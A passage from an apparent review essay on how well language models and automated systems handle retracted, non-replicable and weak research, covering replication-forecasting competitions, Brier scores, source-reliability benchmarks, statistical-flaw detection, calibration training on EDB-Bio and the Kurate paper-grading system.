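A retraction notice is also only one short document among everything written about the paper. Articles that cited the paper before its retraction could not have mentioned the notice, and most later ones do not either. *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?* (2026) cites an analysis of a large biomedical archive in which only 5.4% of the passages citing a paper after its retraction mentioned the retraction. Publicity can make this worse. *Can news and social media attention reduce the influence of problematic research?* (2025) reports that retracted papers that got a lot of news or social media attention gained citations after the retraction, perhaps because many researchers never saw the notice.

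Developers often include Wikipedia in training data, and many other websites reuse its text. In *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia*, Shi, Yu and colleagues (2025) traced 1,181 citations of retracted papers in the English edition. Editors had added 51.5% of them before the retraction and another 20.1% afterwards without a warning in the text. The median time until someone removed such a citation or added a warning was 3.68 years, and 32.9% were still uncorrected in October 2024. The median for social science papers was about two years, based on only 60 citations. Editors took longer to correct citations of papers with more academic citations.

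Shi and colleagues did not count a warning in a Wikipedia article's reference list as a correction, because readers may not look there. A program called RetractionBot puts its warnings mainly in that list. If a developer strips the references from Wikipedia articles before training, as the K2-V2 team did with arXiv papers, the warning disappears but the claim stays in the text. Deleting retracted papers from the corpus would not remove Wikipedia sentences that repeat their claims. Even if a warning stays in the training text, a model may still learn the claim beside it.

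### Weak papers that stay in their journals

Even a complete list of retractions would cover only a small part of the weak literature. The retraction rates Oppenlaender reports differ 80-fold between Elsevier and Hindawi, and he points out that such differences reflect publishers' willingness and ability to act as well as the amount of misconduct. The computing society ACM, which calls its threshold for retraction "extremely high", has retracted 354 papers, 98.3% of them related to a single incident.

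About half of the papers in the SCORE project failed to replicate. At that rate, around 5,000 of 10,000 papers would fail to replicate, while a publisher with Elsevier's retraction rate would retract about four. The comparison is rough because the fields differ, but the gap is too large to depend on exact figures.

*Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) describes an AI research system that looks for ways to improve self-control. If the system retrieves only the early papers on ego depletion, it will find consistently positive results and may propose the idea as promising. Chauhan wants developers to score such systems on whether they account for retractions, but that would not catch this error, because the early findings failed to replicate but the papers were not retracted. Most of the 174 studies that Rebecca Sear found to have used the national IQ dataset have not been retracted either,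 so a model with a complete record of retractions would still have no warning about them.

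## Forecasting which findings will replicate

Most weak papers have never been retracted or put through a replication, so a model has no verdict to recall. To warn a user about such a paper, it has to judge the evidence for itself. Researchers test this ability by giving a forecaster a published claim, asking how likely it is to replicate, and comparing the forecast with the replication's result.

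Forecasting replications tests judgement rather than memory only if the outcome is unpublished when the forecaster answers. Many Labs 2 published its results in 2018, so they don't provide a clean test of today's models, which may have seen them in training. SCORE released its main outcomes only in 2026, which gave its organisers time to collect forecasts before anyone could look up the results.

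Even when a replication's result is secret, a model may rely on recall to forecast it. The model may have learned about a failed replication of a closely related finding, or about doubts about a research group, and rated the claim less likely to replicate for that reason. Human experts legitimately use such knowledge too, but it means a good forecast doesn't prove that the forecaster understood the study's methods.

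### How the Brier score works

The usual measure of a forecast is the Brier score. The forecaster gives each claim a probability of replicating, and the score is the average squared gap between that probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the claim replicates and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who knows nothing can guarantee a score of 0.25 by always answering 0.5.

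Suppose there are ten claims and five of them replicate. One forecaster answers 0.7 for the claims it expects to replicate and 0.3 for the others, and is right about eight of the ten. Its score is:

(8 × 0.3² + 2 × 0.7²) / 10 = 0.17

A second forecaster answers 0.95 or 0.05 and is right about six:

(6 × 0.05² + 4 × 0.95²) / 10 = 0.36

The second forecaster is right more often than chance, but it scores much worse than a forecaster who always answers 0.5. The same six correct calls would have scored 0.24 if its answers had been 0.6 or 0.4.

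The Brier score reflects both calibration and ranking accuracy. A forecaster is well calibrated if about 70% of the claims it rates 0.7 replicate, and likewise for other probabilities. Ranking accuracy is usually measured by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen claim that replicated was given a higher probability than a randomly chosen one that failed. AUROC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. A forecaster who gave 0.9 to five claims that replicated and 0.8 to five that failed would have a perfect AUROC but a Brier score of 0.325. Its ranking would be useful for choosing which studies to check, but its probabilities would badly mislead anyone who took them literally.

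### People and machines in SCORE

SCORE commissioned forecasts from two teams that gathered them from people and three that built automated systems. Of the first two, Replication Markets ran surveys and prediction markets, in which participants trade contracts that pay out if a study replicates. The final price serves as the group's estimate of the probability that the study will replicate. repliCATS had groups discuss each claim and then combined their estimates mathematically.

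The two teams covered 3,000 papers. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* reports that prediction markets and discussion groups both had a median AUROC of 0.76 when checked against 37 replications. The markets were right about 73% of the claims and the discussion groups about 68%. The New York Times reported that the experts were right about three-quarters of the time on a larger set of 132 replications.

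The automated systems did much worse. *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* (Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) describes three, whose methods included markets of trading programs, models built on interpretable features of a paper, and analysis of a paper's arguments. All three failed to separate claims that replicated from claims that didn't.

The systems may have failed partly because they were designed to predict what human experts would say. The developers chose that target because they had few replication outcomes to learn from. The systems matched the overall distribution of expert judgements modestly well, but a system can give high and low scores in about the right proportions and still give them to the wrong claims. None of the methods that Rajtmajer and colleagues list is a general-purpose language model, so the failure is weak evidence about what today's chatbots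 could do.

Combining people and programs may improve forecasts. Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, trained trading programs on 402 earlier replication outcomes and had them trade alongside people on 30 SCORE claims whose outcomes were still unpublished. The mixed markets generally did at least as well as program-only markets, except in marketing and education. Each field had only five claims, so one surprising replication could reverse a field's result.

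### How much a p-value predicts

Human forecasts of replication are a modest benchmark. In *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026) found a correlation of 0.43 between market prices and outcomes (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.69). Average survey answers had a correlation of 0.26 with outcomes, and the interval included zero. They conclude that running a replication is far more informative than predicting one.

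A simple formula can predict replication about as well as prediction markets. In *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?*, Vu and Faridani (2026) used only the test results in the original papers to estimate how large the true effects in a field tend to be, correcting for selective publication. They then calculated how often a finding with a given p-value (the probability that researchers compare with the 5% threshold) should be significant again in a new sample. On 70 studies with known outcomes, the formula had a Brier score of 0.216 and the markets had 0.220 (lower is better). The formula did better in economics, the markets did better on social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*, and they tied in psychology at 0.243, barely better than always predicting a 50% chance.

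The overall difference is too small to show that the formula is better than the traders. But the formula used almost no information, while the traders could draw on the whole paper and their knowledge of the field. So when a system is given the p-value along with the claim, its score is evidence that it can judge a study's methods only if it beats a formula like this one.

Vu and Faridani also distinguish the chance that a finding fails to replicate from the chance that it is false. They estimate that in experimental economics, a finding with a p-value of 0.05 has only a 25% chance of being significant again in a study of the same size, but the chance that the true effect is close to zero is just 16%. A 25% replication forecast therefore doesn't justify a chatbot in saying that a finding is probably false.

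### A public competition in three rounds

The Center for Open Science, the non-profit that coordinated SCORE's replications, opened a competition for automated forecasts in 2025. Teams received hundreds of past replication outcomes as training data and a new set of claims to score from 0 to 1 (Center for Open Science, *Predicting Replicability Challenge*, 2025). One claim was that people who perceive more conflict between their goals feel more pressed for time. For each claim, teams got the wording, details of the article and, where available, the effect size and p-value. They could also obtain the full papers.

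| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | October 2025 | January 2026 | June 2026 |
| Source of the outcomes | SCORE | SCORE | A project on health behaviour |
| Claims scored | 132 | 130 | 41 |
| Share that replicated | 52% | 55% | 46% |
| Teams with a Brier score below 0.25 | 0 of 10 | 15 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
| Replication rate of the top-rated fifth | 4 points above the bottom fifth | 78% | 61% |
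| Replication rate of the bottom-rated fifth | | 33% | 29% |

In the first round, every team's forecasts did better than random numbers, which score about 0.33 on average, but worse than a constant forecast of 0.5. Claims replicated about half the time regardless of what the teams had forecast. The organisers' preprint, *Predicting Replicability Challenge*, reports a median AUROC of 0.53, barely above chance.

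The teams did much better in the second round, with a median AUROC of 0.66 and correct predictions for 63% of claims. They now had the first-round outcomes to train on, and seven of the 15 teams were new. Knowing the overall replication rate can't explain the improvement, because always answering 0.55 would have scored 0.2475, so the teams must have learned something about which claims replicate. They still gave failed claims scores that were too high, centred around 0.5, and the scores for successes and failures overlapped heavily.

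All the claims in the first two rounds came from SCORE, so the teams may have learned patterns peculiar to that collection. The third round tested whether their methods also worked on claims from another project. They did to some extent, since the gap between the top and bottom fifths was 32 percentage points, compared with 45 in the second round. But nearly half the teams scored worse than 0.25.

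The Center for Open Science attributes the decline partly to weaker ranking and probably more to weaker calibration, as the claims that teams were most confident about replicated much less often than predicted. The organisers suggest that teams had anchored on the earlier replication rates, which were up to about ten percentage points higher. That can account for only a small part of the decline. If an otherwise well-calibrated forecaster sets every probability 0.1 too high, its Brier score rises by 0.1², or 0.01. This could push a team from 0.245 to just above the baseline, but overconfidence on unfamiliar material is a more likely cause of the several relatively high scores in the third round. The organisers also mention the change of source and the small number of claims. A fifth of 41 claims is only about eight, so two or three unexpected outcomes could change the rates considerably.

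The results also slightly overstate the teams' accuracy, because each team could submit up to three sets of scores and the comparison used the best. The Center for Open Science explained after the second round that the organisers want systems that consistently score below 0.20 before they consider automated forecasts a viable way to evaluate research.

The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge* does not show how well language models in particular can forecast replications. Teams could use language models or any other automated method, and the organisers did not identify in their posts on the three rounds which entries used which methods. The rules require every team to publicly describe its methods once the competition ends. The organisers promised a fuller analysis for autumn 2026, but searches late that year did not find it.

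### What automated predictors pick up

A predictor can do better than chance for reasons that have little to do with the quality of the evidence. For example, its forecasts may depend on how the paper is written.

Herzenstein, Rosario and colleagues (2024), in *The Language of (Non)Replicable Social Science*, examined 299 studies, mostly from psychology, that other researchers had tried to replicate. Of these, 42% replicated. Models trained to predict replication from facts about each study, including its sample size, p-value, topic and the seniority of the researchers, had an average AUROC of 0.696. Adding the study's text raised this to 0.725. Models trained on the text alone did about as well as those trained on the other facts, at 0.703.

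Papers on findings that replicated tended to be detailed, complex and confident, while those on findings that failed to replicate were vaguer and used more positive words and more language that conveys status or authority. Herzenstein and colleagues suggest that researchers with weaker results may, perhaps without realising it, write more persuasively to compensate. A simpler explanation for the vagueness is that when a paper describes its procedure loosely, replicators have to guess at the details, which may cause the replication to fail.

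The text adds modest value. It improved the forecasts in about 70% of 10,000 random splits between training and test studies, and made no difference or made them worse in the rest. It helped more when models trained on papers published before 2012 predicted the outcomes of later ones, raising AUROC from 0.673 to 0.820, but that was a single test on 63 studies. Abstracts, which are all that some training corpora include of many papers, added nothing useful.

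Writing style is also easy to change. A researcher could have a chatbot rewrite a vague paper in detailed, confident prose without altering the data, and a predictor that relied on style would then rate the finding as more likely to replicate.

An earlier, more ambitious predictor faced this objection. Its developers trained it on the text of 388 replicated studies, then used it to estimate replicability for more than 14,000 psychology papers and to compare branches of psychology. *Replicating replicability modeling of psychology papers* (2023) reports that the training data contained some papers more than once. If copies of the same paper are in both the training and test sets, a model can predict the result correctly by recognising the paper. It also reports that the predictions were correlated with language style, which does not itself make a finding replicate.

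The developers had offered evidence on the other side by showing that the model's predictions also correlated with p-values and sample sizes, which it had not been trained on. The later results from Herzenstein and colleagues suggest that style does carry some information about whether a finding will replicate. A predictor based partly on style could therefore be useful for choosing which papers to check first. It is much less suitable for ranking whole branches of psychology, because they may differ in writing style as well as in how reliable their findings are.

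Other predictors use signs of reputation. The 41 features that Chakravorti and colleagues gave their trading programs include characteristics of the researchers, measures of the journal's standing and funding acknowledgements. Such signs may improve forecasts on average, but they would make a weak study in a prestigious journal seem more likely to replicate than it is.

### Simulated participants as a forecast

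Researchers can also base a forecast on simulated participants. Denitsa Saynova, Kajsa Hansson and colleagues tried this in *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*, using 14 studies from Many Labs 2, nine of which had replicated in people. In one study, participants decide whether to travel 20 minutes for a discount, and they are more willing to go when the discounted item is cheap. The researchers collected 1,000 sets of answers for each setup from GPT-4o and three small open models. They counted a study as predicted to replicate if the answers showed a significant effect in the original direction.

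The highest reported F1 score was 0.77, for the open model Mistral 7B. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and combines the share of studies a model marked as replicable that did replicate with the share of replicable studies it found. At the setting that produced this score, Mistral gave usable answers for 11 studies, seven of which had replicated. Always answering "will replicate" would have given an F1 of 0.78. Mistral got eight of the 11 right, compared with seven for that rule. GPT-4o at its best setting got six of ten right, and the rule would have got seven.

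Saynova and her colleagues put more weight on the finding that models seldom reproduced effects that had failed to replicate in people. But the models also missed many effects that had replicated. Llama 3 8B, at its least random setting, reproduced only one of eight. When a model gave nearly identical answers every time, the researchers often couldn't calculate an effect and counted the study as a failed replication. A model that always picks the same option would therefore appear good at spotting weak studies.

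The low variation also distorted the effects that did appear. At the two lowest randomness settings, 12 simulated effects were larger than 4.0, and one reached 21.6. No effect in Many Labs 2 or the original studies exceeded 2.0.

The test used outcomes that had been public for years. Newer models may also do much better at simulating experiments. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) cites a 2026 *Nature* paper by Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues, *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments*. To help forecast replication, though, a model would also have to predict no effect where the original researchers had mistakenly reported one.

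### Agents that run the analysis

Language models can now write and run code, so they can also check a claim by analysing data. Such a check can establish different things depending on whether the data are new.

*ReplicatorBench* (Nguyen, Soós and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 39 SCORE papers for which human teams had documented a replication from start to finish. The original finding had held up in 20 and failed in 19. The model works as an agent, carrying out a series of steps with tools. It has to extract the details of the study, search the web for suitable new data, plan and run the analysis, and decide whether the result meets the criteria for a successful replication.

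GPT-5 reached the same verdict as the human replicators on 77% of the papers, o3 on 67%, GPT-4o on 62% and GPT-5-mini on 49%. The researchers supplied the new data for the analysis, regardless of what the agent had found in its search. In the main test they also supplied the replicators' code, which the agent translated into Python where necessary. The figures therefore don't show how often GPT-5 could replicate a study on its own, and an agent that ran everything correctly should have agreed with the human team nearly every time. GPT-5 scored 95 out of 100 for executing the analysis, so some of its wrong verdicts came from analyses that ran without trouble. Nguyen and colleagues found that translating code could change the numerical results, and that agents sometimes departed from the plan or misread the output. GPT-5 agreed with the human replicators less often when it had to write the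 code itself.

Finding new data was the hardest step. GPT-5 found at least one required source for 63% of the 19 studies whose replication data were available online, and all the required sources for only 16%. The grading accepted only sources that the human team had used, so GPT-5 may have lost credit for suitable alternatives. The other studies were experiments that needed new participants, which an agent working only with files and code can't provide.

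Reanalysing old data is easier to automate. In June 2026 another team registered a plan to test automated reanalysis on 180 published studies from SCORE's collection, then gave Claude Opus 4.7 each paper, its central claim and the original data. The model wrote its own analysis five times per study, without seeing the original code. It produced a usable estimate for 169 studies. In 80% of these it reached the same conclusion as the original paper, but its effect size estimate was within 0.05 standard deviations of the published one in only 24%. The main results were similar with GPT-5.5 and the open-weight model GLM-5.1.

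Human experts had already reanalysed the data from some of the studies. For those studies, the model agreed with the original conclusion 95% of the time, while the human analysts did so 83% of the time. The model's closer agreement doesn't necessarily mean that its analysis was better. It had the paper, including the published results, and although it was instructed not to copy any statistic, the text may have steered it towards the same choices. Its effect sizes were more closely correlated with the published ones (0.46) than with those of the human analysts (0.11). The researchers suggest that their setup may have encouraged a narrower analysis that stayed close to the original result. If the original conclusion depended on one questionable choice, reanalysis by a model that tends to make the same choice won't reveal the problem.

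An agent of this kind can still catch coding errors and conclusions the data do not support, at far lower cost than a team of experts. But it needs the data, which were available for only 24% of the 600 papers SCORE assessed, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026).

Even a faithful reanalysis can't detect a result that arose by chance in the original sample, because it uses the same data. If 80% of papers pass a reanalysis and only 49% replicate, as in SCORE, then at least 31 of every 100 papers would pass the reanalysis but fail to replicate. The two rates come from different sets of papers, so this number is only illustrative, but SCORE also found that its various measures of credibility were only weakly related to one another. A chatbot that has rerun a study's analysis can tell a user that the numbers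 follow from the data, but not whether the finding would appear in other people.

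## Weighing sources and evidence given in the prompt

When someone asks a chatbot about research, a search often puts several documents in the prompt, and the model has to decide how much weight to give each one. It has to prefer reliable sources, such as an encyclopedia, to unreliable ones, such as an anonymous post. It also has to judge how strongly a result supports a claim, which depends on the study's size and design. A model can do the first without being able to do the second. For example, if it trusts a respected journal but ignores that a study had only 40 participants, it will overstate the finding.

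### Encyclopedias, forums and fan fiction

The AI search products that repeated national IQ figures from ranking websites seemed to lack the first ability. Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025), in *The SMeL Test*, measured this ability under controlled conditions. They had GPT-4o write documents about invented government agencies, crimes and natural disasters, so no model could know the facts from training. The documents imitated Encyclopaedia Britannica, the New York Times, Wikipedia, Reddit, the anonymous forum 4chan, a fan fiction site, and rambling texts of unknown origin. In the prompt, they labelled each document with its source, added some irrelevant web pages, and told the model to ignore untrustworthy sources.

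The test has three tasks. In the first, only an unreliable document contains the answer, so the model should say it doesn't know. In the second, a reliable and an unreliable document give slightly different figures. For example, an encyclopedia entry gives an agency's budget as $11 billion, while a character in a short story recalls $9.5 billion. In the third, the two documents contain different facts, and the model has to write a factual summary that leaves out those from the unreliable document.

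| Task | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o4-mini | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only an unreliable document has the answer | 99.5% | 51.8% | 97.4% | 99.7% |
| A reliable and an unreliable document disagree | 20.3% | 9.3% | 3.5% | 5.4% |
| Summary from a reliable and an unreliable document | 40.8% | 23.2% | 41.7% | 54.0% |

The percentages are error rates, averaged over the different sources or pairs of sources. All the models correctly identified the better sources when asked separately, so the errors did not come from an inability to identify them. In one case, Gemini wrote in its reasoning that fan fiction is not a factual source, but its summary still included a "Climate Resilience Grant Program" that appeared only in the fan fiction.

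GPT-4o answers directly, while the other three models in the table reason in writing first. Ahdritz and Kleiman conclude that reasoning narrows the gap between what models can say about sources and how they use those sources, and that reasoning models do much better on all three tasks. Their figures clearly support this only when the documents disagree. On the first task, o3 repeated the unreliable document as often as GPT-4o did, and on the third it included more unreliable facts. Gemini did better than GPT-4o on all three. Size made little difference within a family, since Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 was seldom better than the 4-billion-parameter one.

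Disagreement between documents may help the model because it shows that at least one figure is wrong. A search on a weak finding often won't turn up such disagreement, since it may return the original paper and several articles repeating it but no failed replication. The models did worst on the first task, which is closer to that situation.

Some of the errors are debatable. Error rates on the summary task were highest with Reddit posts, which influenced 57% to 87% of the summaries, depending on the model and the reliable source. But Ahdritz and Kleiman class Reddit as potentially trustworthy, and a forum post about a government agency can be accurate. Without the Reddit pairs, the average error rate on the summaries falls to 10% for Gemini and 48% for o3.

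The scoring also counted "I don't know" as an error when documents disagreed. In a version with real news articles, Ahdritz and Kleiman paired Reuters reports with articles from unreliable sites and inserted a conflicting invented detail, such as the colour of someone's shirt. Gemini made errors on 24% of the pairs, but most of these were cases where it declined to answer (22% of the pairs), so it seldom chose the unreliable version. When asked to explain, it usually described the Reuters article as more trustworthy, but it still did not use that article's answer.

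### Track records in newer models

Searches found no rerun of the SMeL Test on models from 2026. The closest successor, *What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026), tested 13 models on 500 invented scenarios. In a typical scenario, two observers disagree about a fact, and the prompt includes how often each has been right before. The researchers asked each model which observer had the better record and, in a separate conversation, which version to accept. They then swapped the two records and left everything else the same, which should change the choice of a model that relies on track records.

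The researchers also varied whether the reports came from separate observations or all repeated a single one. The difference matters for published research because ten articles based on one press release are not ten independent pieces of evidence.

| Model | Correctly identified the better record | Change in choices after the swap | Effect of independent observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 points | 0.7 points |
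| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 points | 26.9 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 points | 18.3 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 points | 55.0 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 points | 70.2 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 points | 0.4 points |

These scenarios have no single right answer, so a small effect is not necessarily a mistake. GPT-5.4 may have had a defensible preference for independent observations over past accuracy. Qwen3.8-27B's choices, which hardly depended on either, are harder to defend. All six models were right about 97% of the time or more when the prompt included a trusted check of the fact, so they differed mainly when the evidence left room for doubt, as it usually does in research on people.

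Prompts can change how much a model uses what it recognises. When Zhang and colleagues gave two Qwen models an explicit principle for weighing the evidence, the effect of track records grew by 39 and 47 points. The result with teachers' questions was similar, as one added sentence led the models to make corrections they were already able to make.

Other researchers use real outlets. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) describes Learn2Discern, a benchmark that attributes altered answers to news organisations with known reliability scores. It distinguishes models that misjudge an outlet from models that judge it correctly but don't act on that judgement. The benchmark's developers also point out that an outlet's overall rating may not fit a particular claim. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) compares newspapers, governments and social media as sources while keeping the conflicting facts equally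 plausible. None of these tests presents the same study under different journal names, which would show how far a model relies on a journal's reputation instead of assessing the study.

### Flaws in statistics and study design

Models can often find a study's flaws when a user asks for criticism. In *ChatGPT as Research Scientist*, Lehr, Caliskan and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 six fictional psychology research protocols. In one, the researchers stop collecting data as soon as the result becomes significant. GPT-4 scored 8.86 out of 10 when such problems were explicit and 7.26 when they were only implied. GPT-3.5 scored 5.39 and 4.05. But all six protocols had flaws, so the test could not detect false alarms like the "clear errors" that other models reported in most papers.

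*Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) compared how models and experts rated the strength of evidence in research on microbes and cancer. Their ratings were similar, though GPT-5 was slightly stricter than the experts and two Gemini 2.5 models were slightly more lenient.

Models do worse when they have to notice a problem while doing something else. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, wrote workplace chats in which four sources gave different estimates of a figure, and asked six models for their own estimate. One source supported its figure by describing its method, and the researchers varied whether its statistics were possible.

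In one example, a source gives a customer retention rate of 75% with a 95% confidence interval from 74.97% to 75.03%. With a sample of 2,400, the margin on each side should be about:

1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 2,400) = 0.017, or 1.7 percentage points

The interval should therefore be about 3.5 points wide, but the reported one is only 0.06. Each of the six models identified this flaw at least 95% of the time when it reviewed the claim on its own. In the group chat, however, impossible statistics increased a source's influence about 74% as much as valid ones did, on average across the models and subjects. The five models whose reasoning was visible questioned the interval in only 12% to 29% of the retention chats. Even when they did, they endorsed the source about half to three-quarters of the time.

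The researchers then added a checklist that named the exact statistical checks to make, which helped GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 tell good statistics from bad. On a scale where 0 means following the other sources and 1 means following the source with the statistics, the checklist lowered GPT-5.4's reliance on impossible figures by 0.22 and on valid ones by only 0.04. For Claude Opus 4.5, the reductions were 0.39 and 0.18. The researchers describe the result as blanket scepticism, because every model that relied less on impossible statistics also relied less on valid ones, but this slightly overstates the result for some models. To write such a checklist, a user would need to suspect the right problem in advance.

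In *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025) tested 24 models on real medical studies of varying size and design. They took 284 questions from 100 reviews by Cochrane, an organisation that summarises medical evidence. They gave the models the studies behind each conclusion and asked whether a treatment made an outcome higher, lower or no different, or whether the evidence was uncertain or insufficient. The best model, DeepSeek V3, matched the reviewers on 62% of the questions. Accuracy fell steadily as the reviewers' certainty in the evidence fell, and the researchers conclude that every model lacked scepticism towards low-quality findings.

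Some of that failure may have occurred because the models had the full text of only 114 of the 329 articles and just the abstracts of the rest. The test also did not vary sample size or design separately, so it doesn't show which weakness the models missed.

*The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (Tayebi Arasteh, 2026) reports an even weaker result for 22 open models, which did no better than chance when asked to grade the strength of evidence behind one-sentence clinical claims. A simple classifier trained on the models' internal activity recovered the grades with a median AUROC of 0.718, but it relied largely on wording and did not transfer to other topics or grading systems. The sentences contained little or no detail about the studies behind them, so this result does not show how well these models would judge a paper they could read.

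### How far one result should change a forecast

Grades such as "weak" and "strong" don't specify how much a new result should change anyone's mind. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (October 2026) introduced EDB-Bio, a benchmark that measures this with probabilities. It contains 96,000 biological hypotheses for training and separate ones for testing. Each concerns whether a drug changes a gene's activity in a cancer cell line, whether such a cell line needs a particular gene to grow, or whether a genetic variant influences a human trait.

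The model sees a hypothesis and up to 16 related experimental results, such as the same drug's effect in other cells, and states the probability that the hypothesis is true. The correct answer comes from a measurement that the researchers kept out of the prompt. To study how each result changes the forecast, they also tested the model on some hypotheses with no evidence, then with one result, then two, and so on.

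They measure each change as a weight of evidence. If p is the probability of a hypothesis, its odds are p / (1 − p), and the weight of a new result is:

10 × log₁₀(new odds / old odds)

The unit for the weight of evidence is the deciban. Suppose a model gives a hypothesis a 50% chance, reads that a related drug had the predicted effect, and raises its estimate to 80%. The odds have gone from 1:1 to 4:1, so the weight is 10 × log₁₀(4), or about 6 decibans. The same weight would raise a 90% estimate only to about 97%. Working with odds lets researchers compare updates that start from different probabilities.

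An update is an overreaction if it is larger than the outcomes justify. When a model updates by 6 decibans, the odds that the hypothesis turns out to be true should be four times the odds in cases where the estimate began at a similar probability and hardly changed. The slope of the relationship between updates and outcomes is ideally 1, and a lower slope means overreaction. Every model tested had a slope below 1. The lowest was 0.13, for the open model Qwen3 when it answered without written reasoning. At that slope, the update in the example should have been about 0.8 decibans, enough to raise the estimate from 50% to only about 55%. The true slopes may be somewhat higher, because random variation in a model's stated probabilities also looks like overreaction.

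### Good ranking with poor probabilities

| Forecaster | Brier score (lower is better) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Always answering 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.277 | 0.752 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.288 | 0.737 |
| Qwen3, without written reasoning | 0.334 | 0.661 |
| Qwen3 after training, stating a probability in text | 0.193 | 0.773 |
| Qwen3 after training, with a numerical output | 0.177 | 0.820 |

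Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol ranked true hypotheses above false ones much more often than chance, but their Brier scores were worse than if they had always answered 0.5, mainly because their probabilities were generally too low. A model can give probabilities that are too low on average and still overreact to each new result, for example by jumping between 5% and 40% when it should stay near 50%.

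The low probabilities may partly reflect sensible expectations about biology. Igoe and colleagues built the benchmark so that half the hypotheses are true, but only about 9% of the original drug measurements and 10% of the gene measurements were positive. If a model starts at 9% and the evidence multiplies the odds by five, it should answer 33%, but the right answer would be 83% in a set where half the hypotheses are true. In line with this explanation, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.202 on genetic variants, where the original data contain few negative results. Base rates can't explain everything, however, because telling the models to start from 50% improved their calibration only modestly and made their rankings worse.

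Ranking hypotheses well also doesn't prove that a model weighed the evidence. Both commercial models had an AUROC of about 0.80 on the gene hypotheses, but in the step-by-step test, giving them all 16 results barely changed the average probability they assigned to the correct answer. Much of their success on the gene hypotheses may have come from information about the genes learned in training.

### Training on a proper scoring rule

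A scoring rule is strictly proper if forecasters get the best expected score only by stating the probability they believe. The Brier score, where lower is better, has this property. If a hypothesis has a 70% chance of being true, answering 0.7 gives an expected score of 0.21, while answering 1 gives 0.30.

The researchers trained versions of Qwen3 with the Brier score or a similar rule. As the table shows, both versions without written reasoning beat the commercial models on both ranking and the Brier score. The version that states a probability in text had a slope of 0.89, so its updates were close to the right size. The version with a numerical output made better forecasts overall, but its slope was only 0.41, which shows that a model can forecast well and still overreact to individual results.

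This comparison favored Qwen3, which had trained on tens of thousands of examples in the same format. Some measurements used as test answers had also appeared as evidence in training, including 53% of those on genetic variants. Removing them changed the trained models' average Brier scores by at most 0.005, so the overlap explains little of the improvement.

Much less of the improvement carried over to unfamiliar subjects. When the researchers trained the numerical version on two subjects and tested it on the third, it kept 70% of the full improvement in Brier score for drugs, 46% for genes and 26% for genetic variants. It beat a constant answer of 0.5 only on genes. Calibration carried over fairly well, but the improvement in separating true from false hypotheses almost disappeared. The calibration result may be partly artificial, since half the hypotheses in every subject were true and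 a model could learn to keep its answers near 50%.

### From cell lines to claims about people

EDB-Bio tests biology and leaves out much of what makes research on people hard to judge. Its drug and gene results come from large screens that include negative findings, while a search on a psychological claim will mostly return positive ones. The benchmark also gives each result in a standard format and clearly defines what the researchers measured. But two studies of prejudice may use the same word for different questionnaires, and a model that misses the difference will combine results that aren't comparable.

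A hypothesis in EDB-Bio also counts as true if one further measurement passes a fixed threshold, but a single replication may not settle a claim about how people behave, which may hold in one country or age group and fail in another.

The method of measuring updates could still be applied to social science. Researchers could show a model a famous psychology experiment, then a failed replication with ten times as many participants, and compare the weight it gives each. Models might overreact there too, but EDB-Bio does not test that. Little of the skill in ranking hypotheses transferred between branches of biology, so a model trained on cell lines would probably need new training to judge social science.

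### Grading papers on eight criteria

A model can check how carefully researchers conducted and reported a study instead of forecasting whether a claim is true. *Kurate* (Vowels and Cummins, 2026) describes a system that does this for medical papers. The system gathers each paper's trial registration and protocol where available, and language models then extract facts and link each one to a passage in the documents.

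Kurate scores the paper on eight aspects: statistical power, whether the design supports a causal conclusion, preregistration, selective reporting, whether the measurements are valid, whether the researchers specified their analysis in advance, transparency of reporting, and funding and conflicts of interest. It combines these scores into a grade from A to F. It also includes the paper as evidence, excludes it, or flags it for a person to check. One serious fault, such as compromised randomisation, can exclude a paper regardless of its grade.

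Vowels and Cummins applied Kurate to 4,347 papers, of which 3,913 reported randomised trials. It found problems with statistical power in 64% of the papers and with selective reporting in nearly as many. It excluded 53% of the papers, including 72 of the 280 that received an A.

The researchers validated only Kurate's extraction of facts. On 60 documents that human experts had labelled, the facts Kurate extracted matched the experts' in 91% of checks for trial protocols and 79% for published results. It was weaker on some details that matter for judging a study. It found the correct justification for the sample size in only 57% of results papers and the correct confidence intervals in 63%. The researchers state that nobody has yet tested Kurate's scores, grades or decisions to exclude papers in the same way. We therefore don't know whether it was right to exclude more than half the papers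 or was far too strict.

Missing documents may also lower a grade. Only 4% of papers from before 2000 received a C or better, compared with 71% of those from 2020 onwards. Vowels and Cummins say that better access to registrations and protocols may explain part of this increase. Many older psychology studies have no registration, and Kurate could mark them down on several of its eight aspects for that one reason.

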